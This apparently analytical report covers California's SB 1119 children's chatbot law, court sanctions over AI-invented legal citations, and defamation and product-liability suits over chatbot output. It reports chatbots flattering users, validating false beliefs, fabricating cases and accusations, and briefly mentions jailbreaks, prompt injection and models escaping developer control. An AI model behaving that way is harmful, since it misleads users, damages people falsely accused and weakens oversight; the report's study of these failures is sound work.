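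According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the wording of the second step comes from California's consumer privacy law, which uses it to define a "dark pattern", such as a web page that hides the button for refusing data collection. Newspapers and AI researchers did not supply this part of the definition. In December 2025, the attorneys general had called sycophantic outputs dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy".

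The first step is harder to trace. AB 1064, a 2025 bill, had two similar clauses. One was a ban on putting validation of a user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, and the other was a ban on pursuing engagement at the expense of safeguards. The new definition looks like a compressed version of them. The ballot measure may have been a step in between, since the bills built on it, but the committee analyses don't attribute the word "sycophantic" to it.

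Two invented replies show how the definition would have worked. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to leave school to write songs, and asks whether that is wise. The first reply is gushing:

> What a brave idea! You're the most gifted writer I've ever talked to. Show me another song?

The second is brief and false:

> Yes. People who leave school early earn just as much.

| Test | Gushing reply | Brief, false reply |
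|---|---|---|
| Researchers' test: would the answer change if she wanted to stay in school? | Sycophantic if it would | Sycophantic if it would |
| The bill's "sycophantic" | Probably, since it approves of her wish and invites her to continue | Probably not, since nothing in it keeps her talking |
| The bill's "excessively sycophantic" | Only if the praise is likely to impair her decision | No, because it fails the first step |
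| The enacted law's rule on flattery | Probably a violation | No violation |

The brief reply could easily do more damage, because it gives her a false reason to act. The bill would probably have missed it because the bill's definition depended on engagement. The definition also covered only "preferences or desires", whereas staff described sycophancy as reinforcing a user's beliefs too. If a teenager became convinced, as Allan Brooks did, that he had broken the world's encryption, a chatbot that agreed would be validating a belief. A court might have treated his wish to be right as a desire, but the drafters could have avoided relying on that interpretation by keeping the word "beliefs".

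The definition would have worked better for judging a new version of a model than a single reply. A company that compares two versions can see whether the more agreeable one brings people back more often, as OpenAI's employees reportedly saw before the April 2025 update. An auditor with access to such results could judge the effect on engagement, which a parent could only guess at from a chat log.

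### The word disappears

Trade groups criticized the definition of "sycophantic" throughout the spring and early summer. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called the term pejorative and its definition subjective, and asked legislators to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the rule was too vague for companies to comply with and would lead them to censor too much. Committee staff suggested that Padilla clarify the definition.

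The Assembly amended SB 1119 on 17 August, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The text published by CalMatters (2026) shows that the amendment removed both definitions and that neither was restored. The amended bill instead listed things a companion chatbot should not do with a child, including expressing romantic interest, claiming a special relationship with the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

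The coalition had asked for a list of conduct and got one, which is the clearest sign of industry influence in the bill's history. But advocates influenced what went on the list. A teachers' union, the Children's Advocacy Institute and others had asked for rules against simulated intimacy, affection or friendship, and several of the new items met part of that request. On 28 August another amendment removed one of those items, a ban on "expressing an emotional attachment to the child".

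People will still disagree about when praise is excessive, but the new rule on flattery is easier to apply. A reader can compare the praise with the child's message, without having to prove what the company wanted or how the reply affected the child's decisions. However, the law now covers sycophancy mainly as a matter of tone, so a chatbot that calmly agrees with a dangerous mistake doesn't violate the rule on flattery.

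The August amendments changed much more than this definition.

| Subject | Version of 25 June | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year, after the attorney general set rules | First by 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue under $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Warning parents | Within 12 hours if a linked account showed a substantial risk of harm | For an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, a warning as soon as practicable or a direct link to a crisis line |
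| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Removed |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Required, in anonymised form | Removed |
| Default limits on use | One hour per session, two hours a day | Unchanged |

The bill also received its name, Adam's Law, on 28 August, more than five months after its main provisions first appeared, so the name does not explain why the drafters included them. It is a public tribute to Adam Raine and probably made the bill harder to oppose. According to LegiScan, the Senate set AB 2023 aside on 30 August at Padilla's request. SB 1119 passed the Assembly the next day.

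### Which failures got duties of their own

Most of SB 1119 takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent certain kinds of chatbot behaviour with children. They must also assess the risk of "covered harm", which includes foreseeable physical or financial harm and severe psychological harm, whatever failure causes it. The table shows how the law treats the failures that reporters described.

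| Failure | Treatment in SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Its own duties, including a crisis protocol |
| Claiming to be human or conscious, or simulating romance | Its own prohibitions |
| Flattery | Its own prohibition, if the praise is excessive |
| Agreeing with a false belief | Indirect, through the risk assessment |
| Safeguards that weaken over time | Partly covered, through limits on memory and time |
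| Hallucination | Indirect, through the risk assessment and a ban on diagnosing or treating children |
| Jailbreaks | Indirect, through the duty to take reasonable measures |
| Prompt injection | No duty of its own |

The clause on weakening safeguards requires companies to switch off, by default, the feature that lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in new ones. For users aged 16 and 17, companies may leave it on if they have effective controls against "the risk of degradation" of their safety measures. The clause includes limits on the number of turns in a conversation as one possible control, which Microsoft used to control Bing in 2023. This part of the law best matches a known cause, since memory and long conversations featured in several of the reported cases.

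The bill imposes no duty of accuracy, although hallucination was the best-known of these failures and staff had explained it to legislators in detail. One reason may be that the bill was about children's relationships with chatbots, whereas a wrong answer about history is a problem for everybody. The ban on diagnosis does cover an important source of danger, but it isn't aimed at inaccuracy, since it applies to accurate medical advice as well as invented advice.

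Drafters came closest to a rule on jailbreaks in the 17 August version, with a default setting that would have stopped children from giving a chatbot standing instructions. People can use such instructions to assign it a character with no rules. The drafters removed the setting on 28 August, perhaps because it would also have stopped a child from asking for shorter answers or simpler words. That left the general duty to take reasonable measures. The law has no exception for a child who gets round the safeguards, so a company would have to argue that its measures were reasonable even though they failed.

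The largest gap is the lack of protection for adults. Brooks, Eugene Torres and Jacob Irwin were all adults when newspapers described their delusions, and those stories did much to spread the word "sycophancy". SB 1119's rules on flattery, memory and time would not have protected them unless a company applied the children's settings to everyone instead of checking ages. Adults in California still have only SB 243's suicide protocol and its notice that a chatbot isn't human. Coverage of adults helped introduce the concept of sycophancy, but legislators applied it to children, probably because the state has more legal authority and political support when it protects minors.

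### Free speech and scope

American Innovators Network argued that the rule on sycophancy might violate the US Constitution's First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that constitutional rights belong to people. Its staff quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped without violating the First Amendment. They also cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that protection may weaken as software takes over decisions from its makers.

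The committee acknowledged the opposing argument, made by Eugene Volokh and other legal scholars, that when a small group of people carefully shape a model's output to express their views, the output may carry those people's speech. That argument is awkward for critics of sycophancy such as the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill and called sycophancy "a curated design choice". The more deliberately a company designs a chatbot's personality, the easier it is to blame the company for flattery, but the stronger its claim that the personality is its own expression. If flattery is an accidental result of training, both the free speech claim and the accusation of intent are weaker.

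Sunstein also warned that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of people, which could include those who want to read it. Staff answered that courts might not extend children's right to information to text that a machine generates to keep them engaged. They added that the bill mostly covered conduct toward children for which an adult could be prosecuted or sued. That argument is good for grooming or encouraging suicide but poor for excessive praise, which an adult can legally give a child.

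The Senate Judiciary Committee examined only the rules on notices and advertising, which it thought courts would probably uphold. It noted that the advertising rules were clear prohibitions, whereas an earlier California law on children's privacy had subjective requirements, based on possible detriment to a child, that companies had challenged as vague. The phrase "excessively sycophantic" was closer to those subjective requirements. Replacing it with a list probably made the law easier to defend in court, though nobody will know until a company challenges it.

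The industry coalition also complained that a bill about child safety might regulate chatbots for adults, because some provisions protected "users" while others protected "children". Legislators responded by rewriting most of the provisions about "users" to refer to child users, and limiting most duties to companies that allow children on their products. They also exempted chatbots that universities provide only for education and that employers provide only for work.

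TechNet, a trade group, complained that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad because it included general-purpose assistants. It argued that a 17-year-old using one for schoolwork would face the same time limits as a child confiding in a companion chatbot. The Assembly committee's staff reported this complaint without ruling on it, but they noted in their description of the technology that ChatGPT and Gemini can also act as companions, since many general-purpose systems use emotional language and can recall earlier conversations. Adam Raine, for example, had first used ChatGPT for homework.

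TechNet also objected that companies would have to follow two sets of rules, since SB 243 already required disclosures and reminders for minors. The final law addresses this by deleting SB 243's special duties towards minors. Read literally, the deletion takes effect with the rest of the statute on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them start six months later. Companies may therefore have no state duty to remind minors to take breaks during those six months, although SB 243's suicide protocol continues to apply throughout.

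Some child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at the University of San Diego, opposed the April version because it covered only severe psychological harm. The industry coalition objected to the same wording, arguing that children differ too much for companies to predict what would severely harm a "reasonable child". Legislators kept the wording, and in the final version a child who sues over emotional harm must show "serious emotional distress".

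### New York and the other states

Within about nine months, language from California's vetoed AB 1064 was used in a New York bill and then proposed again in California. By July 2026, New York legislators had passed S9051B, a chatbot bill that built on AB 1064. The Children's Advocacy Institute and another group, Parent Collective, then offered to support California's SB 1119 if Padilla adopted parts of the New York bill. California's committee staff suggested aligning the two bills, particularly on simulated intimacy, affection and friendship.

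In 2026, state legislators considered about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. National coverage is one obvious explanation, because people in all 37 states could read about the same deaths. But a bill count has some of the same problems as an incident count. AB 2023 and SB 1119 were almost identical, so a simple count would include both even though only one became law. And when legislators copy a bill from another state, the copy is evidence that the text spread, but not that there was a separate local concern behind it.

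Researchers could compare the texts of the bills to distinguish the influence of news coverage from that of copying. If legislators were mainly reacting to the news, their bills should differ in wording and cover whatever their local press had emphasised. Bills based on a common model should share unusual phrases, including some that no newspaper used. S9051B's use of AB 1064's language fits the copying explanation, but one example isn't enough to draw a conclusion about 37 states.

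### Families, advocates and companies

Grieving families could reach legislators without relying entirely on the press. Garcia's campaign for SB 243 is the best example, but her lawsuit was national news before the campaign began, and coverage may have made legislators more willing to listen to her. The attorneys general had also received complaints directly. Family testimony is the strongest alternative to news coverage as an explanation for why California acted at all, but it doesn't explain the audit rules, the privacy rules or the legal definition of sycophancy.

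The involvement of advocacy groups explains more of the text. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, helped to write the ballot measure and supported SB 1119. There is also evidence that the bills' supporters shared wording. AB 2023's authors said it aimed to address "suicidal ideation, sycophancy, and isolation", and the same phrase appears in letters from the Transparency Coalition, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and the Los Angeles school district. The letters were probably all based on one summary of the bill. By 2026, lobbying material was spreading the word "sycophancy" through the Legislature, so people who used it in letters had not necessarily learned it from the news.

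OpenAI helped draft the measure that the bills built on, and trade groups then weakened the bills through amendments. TechNet recalled that legislators had also removed an audit requirement from SB 243 after talks with industry. In 2026 the requirement survived, but with a later start and less frequent audits. The press may also have influenced the law, because OpenAI might not have proposed rules for children's chatbots if it had not faced bad publicity and lawsuits over those chatbots.

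The most immediate cause of the 2026 bills was the governor's promise. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the bills came out of meetings in both houses "to respond to the Governor's veto of AB 1064". Without that veto, SB 1119 would probably not have existed, at least not in 2026, because a stricter law would already have been in force. Senator Padilla's office also says the bills build on SB 243.

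The evidence that news coverage made the subject important is stronger than the evidence that it shaped the law's contents. Staff used newspaper stories to show that the danger was real, and SB 1119 passed its first Senate floor vote 39 to 0. But the detailed rules can mostly be traced to other sources, including privacy law, AB 1064, the ballot measure and lobbyists' letters. The word "sycophantic" is the best candidate for a contribution from the news. SB 243 had no rule about sycophancy when Padilla introduced it in January 2025, and the word entered the 2026 bills after newspapers had spent a year making it familiar. However, legislators could have taken it from the attorneys general or from research, and they removed it before the final vote.

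### Laws on catastrophic risk

Legislators also passed laws on the most extreme dangers of AI, even though none of these had produced a victim whose family could speak at a hearing. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Such risks include a model helping someone to build a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

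The categories came mainly from experts. After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise the state. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on the report the group published in June 2025. In the European Union, independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. The code was published in July 2025, and its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

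The experts also worked amid press coverage. Newspapers had reported warnings of human extinction since 2023, and SB 1047 had been the subject of a loud public dispute. Companies lobbied over these rules as well. But the experts began with what a model might be able to do and considered what disasters could follow, whereas legislators wrote the chatbot bills in response to reported deaths and targeted the behaviour that might have caused them.

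The rules drafted in response to reported cases covered romance and flattery, which had been in the news, but not prompt injection, which rarely has a visible victim. Those that started from what AI systems can do left out harms that are individually small or spread over time. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year would not qualify. The EU code's category of harmful manipulation comes closer to covering such a case, but the code describes it in terms of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it wasn't written for chatbots that mislead individual teenagers.

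## Invented citations and false statements in court

California's new chatbot law imposes no duty of accuracy, and few laws elsewhere do, so courts have dealt with hallucinations under much older rules. Some disputes involve lawyers and litigants whose filings cited law that a chatbot had made up. Others involve false chatbot statements about people and businesses. Lawyers clearly had a duty to check what they signed, but it was less clear what an AI company owed a stranger when its product generated a false accusation of a crime against them.

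### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from press reports and his family.

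The judge, P. Kevin Castel, reconstructed what followed in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue his point, then asked for cases and then more cases, which ChatGPT invented. His first request specified the answer he wanted, so a tendency to go along with users may have contributed to what people later called hallucination. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had checked its style but had not looked up any of the cases.

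Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Castel couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Castel received excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts with a man's wrongful death, moves on to a different man who couldn't board an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Schwartz had searched for the full decision and failed to find it, but he did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, three weeks after Castel raised the possibility of sanctions.

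On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He found that both lawyers acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. In his ruling he called the cases "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", and did not use the word "hallucination".

News coverage played no part in exposing the fakes, since the New York Times reported the story on 27 May, two days after Schwartz's admission. But it did affect the penalty, and Castel acknowledged its influence more plainly than most official documents do. He wrote that he had "weighed the significant publicity" in considering what would deter the lawyers from doing this again. *Judge Castel sanctions lawyers who submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, treats the publicity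 as a reason for leniency. That reading makes sense, because the rule limits a sanction to what is needed for deterrence, and a publicly humiliated lawyer needs less deterring.

### New certificates or old duties?

Three days after the Times article, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked whatever it wrote. In the order, he warned that the programs make things up, which he called "hallucinations." Starr told Reuters that he had started drafting the order at a judicial conference where speakers showed chatbots inventing cases, so the news coverage may not have prompted it, despite the timing. Other judges wrote their own orders. Some asked for a certificate like Starr's, some wanted lawyers to disclose any use of AI, and a few banned it.

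In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring everyone who files there, including people without lawyers, to submit a certificate about their use of AI. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 after mostly hostile comments. The court reminded lawyers that existing rules required them to check their filings, and that "I used AI" would not excuse a violation. That July, the American Bar Association similarly issued guidance applying lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty to AI.

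Castel's ruling supports that position. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a signature already certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or a serious case for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law". This duty covers every source of error, including a careless assistant. A rule about AI has to define AI, which is hard now that legal research services use it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

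Defenders of certificates can point to the same ruling. When a judge raises a violation on his own initiative, as Castel did, federal courts in New York require bad faith for sanctions, so carelessness isn't enough. If the opposing side asks for sanctions instead, the lawyer has 21 days to avoid them by withdrawing the filing. Castel himself wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had confessed promptly. The old duty was therefore hard to enforce against someone who honestly mistook ChatGPT for a search engine. A certificate can also warn people before they file, which matters because most known cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and they may never read a bar association's guidance.

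On the other hand, LoDuca signed one declaration without checking the cases, and might well have signed another. In 2026 Florida adopted a rule that looks like a sensible compromise. It requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI.

Some judges no longer think mild penalties work. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer such cases to cite. Castel had assumed that embarrassment would help. Courts still impose small penalties, however. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined $1,000 and given a three-hour course, but still won part of his motion. Lawyers sometimes repeat the mistake even after being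 caught. In June 2026, according to Masnick, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more.

AFP also quotes a January ruling by Linda Kevins, a New York judge, about harm to judges "whose names are falsely invoked as authors of the bogus opinions". Castel had used the same words in 2023. The phrase comes from his opinion, not from a newspaper, which suggests that judges learned how to treat fake cases at least partly from one another.

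### Counting the cases

Simon Willison had expected the publicity around Mata to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. He was writing about a new database of such cases by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 because he found little data on the problem. He collects cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags court decisions. He includes a case only if a court decision found that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits fakes that nobody noticed. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October about two-thirds of the cases were American, partly because American court records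 are easy to search.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports a rise from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. Some of this must have been Charlotin catching up on earlier cases, since he had begun only that spring. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because few cases from 2023 and 2024 have been found. But people rarely recheck the citations in closed cases. If both the judge and the opposing lawyer missed a fake in 2023, it will probably stay hidden, so we would also expect few known cases from those years if detection had improved.

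More AI use contributed. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Evidence from outside the courts suggests that errors did become more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It found that references to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Better detection by readers can't explain that rise, because the audit covered papers whether or not anyone had complained about them.

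In 2026 the trend in court seems to have reversed. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the latest figures are incomplete. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. If only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions were older, and the recent totals will probably keep rising. The count could also fall because errors have become subtler. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read it.

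Charlotin told Robert he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered". American state courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so the known fakes affect a tiny share of cases, though nobody knows how many fakes go unnoticed.

British counts depend heavily on the definition used. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In one of them, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The main fault was the officer's request, so a better model might not have prevented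 the problem.

### False statements about people and products

When a chatbot's falsehood concerns a person or a product, the dispute turns to the company behind the chatbot.

| Dispute | False statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A customer could claim a discount after his flight | Airline lost, February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced a lawsuit for embezzlement | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
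| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A solar company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales | Filed March 2025; no known ruling on liability |
| Starbuck v. Google | An activist faced accusations of sexual assault | Judge let the case proceed, July 2026 |
| Noyb's complaints against OpenAI | A wrong birthday; a father's murder of his sons | No known final decision |

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot answered that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. It linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make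 the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision in Moffatt's case doesn't use the word "hallucination", though articles often present it as an early ruling on the subject. Air Canada never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, and Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have just displayed a badly written stock answer. The tribunal didn't need to know, because the legal test was whether the airline had been careful.

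The Walters case arose from an exchange in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. In a new conversation he supplied only a link. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but later invented a lawsuit that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

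OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) quotes an expert who described hallucination as a limitation of all the major language models and testified that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce it. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) cites hallucination as proof that OpenAI knew its product invented things. He also takes evidence from a news report, quoting Sam Altman's remark in *Fortune* magazine that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

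Judge Tracie Cason nevertheless ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She found that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had conceded he suffered no actual damage. Cason relied on the expert's evidence, which Walters had not tried to rebut. She also rejected the idea that releasing a program known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable for every error, however careful it had been.

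Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to damages because it can point to lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to the complaint, former customers had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The company alleges that Google's AI-generated summary made the claim and cited sources that didn't contain it. Google later moved the case from state to federal court.

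Google, however, has used the word to defend itself publicly. When Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in October 2025 over output from its older chatbot Bard, a spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He added that hallucinations were a well-known issue with all such models. Judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed on ordinary defamation precedents, Claims Journal (2026) reports. The ruling does not indicate who will win. Cason also let Walters's claim go forward, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* noted in January 2024. That claim failed 16 months later.

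Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and his source is the chatbot itself. Adams declined to dismiss the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. Reporters who quoted ChatGPT's "confession" similarly assumed that a chatbot can explain its own behaviour.

Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation instead of defamation law. The regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whether or not an error damages anyone's reputation. Noyb's first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. Ireland's data protection authority took over that complaint in September 2024. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT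 had described as the murderer of two of his sons, in an account that included his real home town.

When noyb announced its first complaint, it repeated the confusion in news coverage by citing the New York Times's figures, which came from Vectara's tests of document summaries, as a rate for chatbots in general. But its legal argument depends on the duty of accuracy, not on those figures or the word "hallucination".

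### Does a warning make a falsehood harmless?

A chatbot's accusation may do no harm if everyone knows that chatbots hallucinate, because nobody should believe it. OpenAI made a version of this argument about Riehl. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and Riehl had seen fictional answers before. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as "describing actual facts". Cason decided that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have understood the accusation that way.

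That reasoning risks confusing what a sentence means with how much a reader trusts it. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories are wrong" on every page would still be making factual claims, unlike someone telling a joke. Walters compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who first admits that a story may be untrue. He also cited a Georgia precedent that even the label "fiction" does not automatically protect a defamatory story, and disputed that Riehl had disbelieved the answer. Riehl had testified, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point."

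The ruling is easier to defend if it depends on what Riehl knew about this particular answer. He had specific reasons to doubt it, including the real complaint, a press release about the complaint, and a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the link. Knowing that chatbots hallucinate is a much weaker reason for doubt, because it applies equally to their true answers. A reader who knew that a chatbot was wrong about people 5% of the time would still have good grounds to believe any one accusation.

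An accusation can also do damage without convincing anyone. Suppose a homeowner is choosing between two equally good solar installers, and an AI summary reports that the state sued one of them for deceiving customers. Even if a warning about AI errors leaves her thinking the summary has only a one-in-five chance of being right, she still has good reason to hire the other company, and the accused installer loses the sale.

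Commentators disagree about the incentives the Walters outcome creates. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. A company could then protect itself with a sentence on the screen, which costs far less than fixing the model. But Walters had a weak case, with only one, sceptical reader of the false output and no damages, so it can't show how much a warning alone protects a company.

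Tedone (2026), a lawyer in London, expects the argument to weaken as people come to trust AI more. Better models would then make each remaining falsehood easier to believe and perhaps easier to sue over. She thinks Walters would also have struggled in England, but for a different reason. A claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

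In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges said the summaries were self-contained statements and gave readers no sign that they might be unreliable, Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, as the Australian university UTS (2026) notes, and Google has said it will appeal. On data protection, Noyb similarly argues that a disclaimer doesn't release a company from its duty of accuracy.

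### Who became responsible

Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, so the word "hallucination" changed little in the law itself. But publicity about the problem took away an excuse. In 2023 Schwartz could at least argue that he had never imagined a chatbot inventing a case. The judge in AFP's report, who imposed the $1,000 fine, wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". Judges can expect lawyers to know about a danger once it is common knowledge, and news coverage, bar guidance and other judges' rulings helped make this one common knowledge.

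AI companies have gained less from the label. In Georgia, evidence that all major models hallucinate helped OpenAI show that it had been reasonably careful, though Walters would have lost anyway for lack of damages. The argument is weaker against people who never used the product. Wolf River had no chance to read a warning before its customers saw the false claim, and it could not have checked an answer that Google was showing to someone else. Moffatt had used the chatbot himself, but the tribunal saw no reason for him to check one part of Air Canada's website against another. It held the airline responsible without asking who had developed the chatbot.

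The label has therefore shifted some responsibility to users who present a chatbot's output as their own work, but it has so far done little to reduce companies' responsibility when the output harms someone else.

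## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: sycophancy as a defect, jailbreaking as a defence

In most lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicide or delusions, the person harmed was the user, so both sides have to explain a conversation that the user helped write. Families argue that the company built a product that validates whatever people tell it, and that this sycophancy is a defect. In response to one family, OpenAI said that their son had misused ChatGPT, and came close to accusing him of jailbreaking it.

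### What a plaintiff has to prove

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even if every copy works as intended. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design contributed to the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That comparison includes whether a safer design was feasible. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not adequately disclose a danger it knew or could have known about. Both claims also require proof of causation, which in California means that the defect or missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. Both are strict liability claims, so even a careful company can lose. Plaintiffs usually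 add negligence claims, which require proof that the company was careless.

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. In an earlier group of cases, a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products for this purpose but let negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had not extended product liability to them. A family suing over a chatbot could likewise win on negligence even if the court rules that the chatbot is not a product.

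### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after a long relationship with one of the app's characters. The app's maker asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims proceed, including design defect and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she rejected the free speech argument, but she wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the argument again later. She also treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, rather than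 ideas or expression within it. A lawyers' summary on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, treats it as still unsettled whether the chatbot was a product.

Conway's distinction matters for sycophancy because flattery consists of words. A missing age check is clearly a feature of an app, but a company could argue that a lawsuit over flattery is a lawsuit over expression. Lawyers can try to avoid that argument by suing over the training and settings that made flattery likely, instead of over particular sentences.

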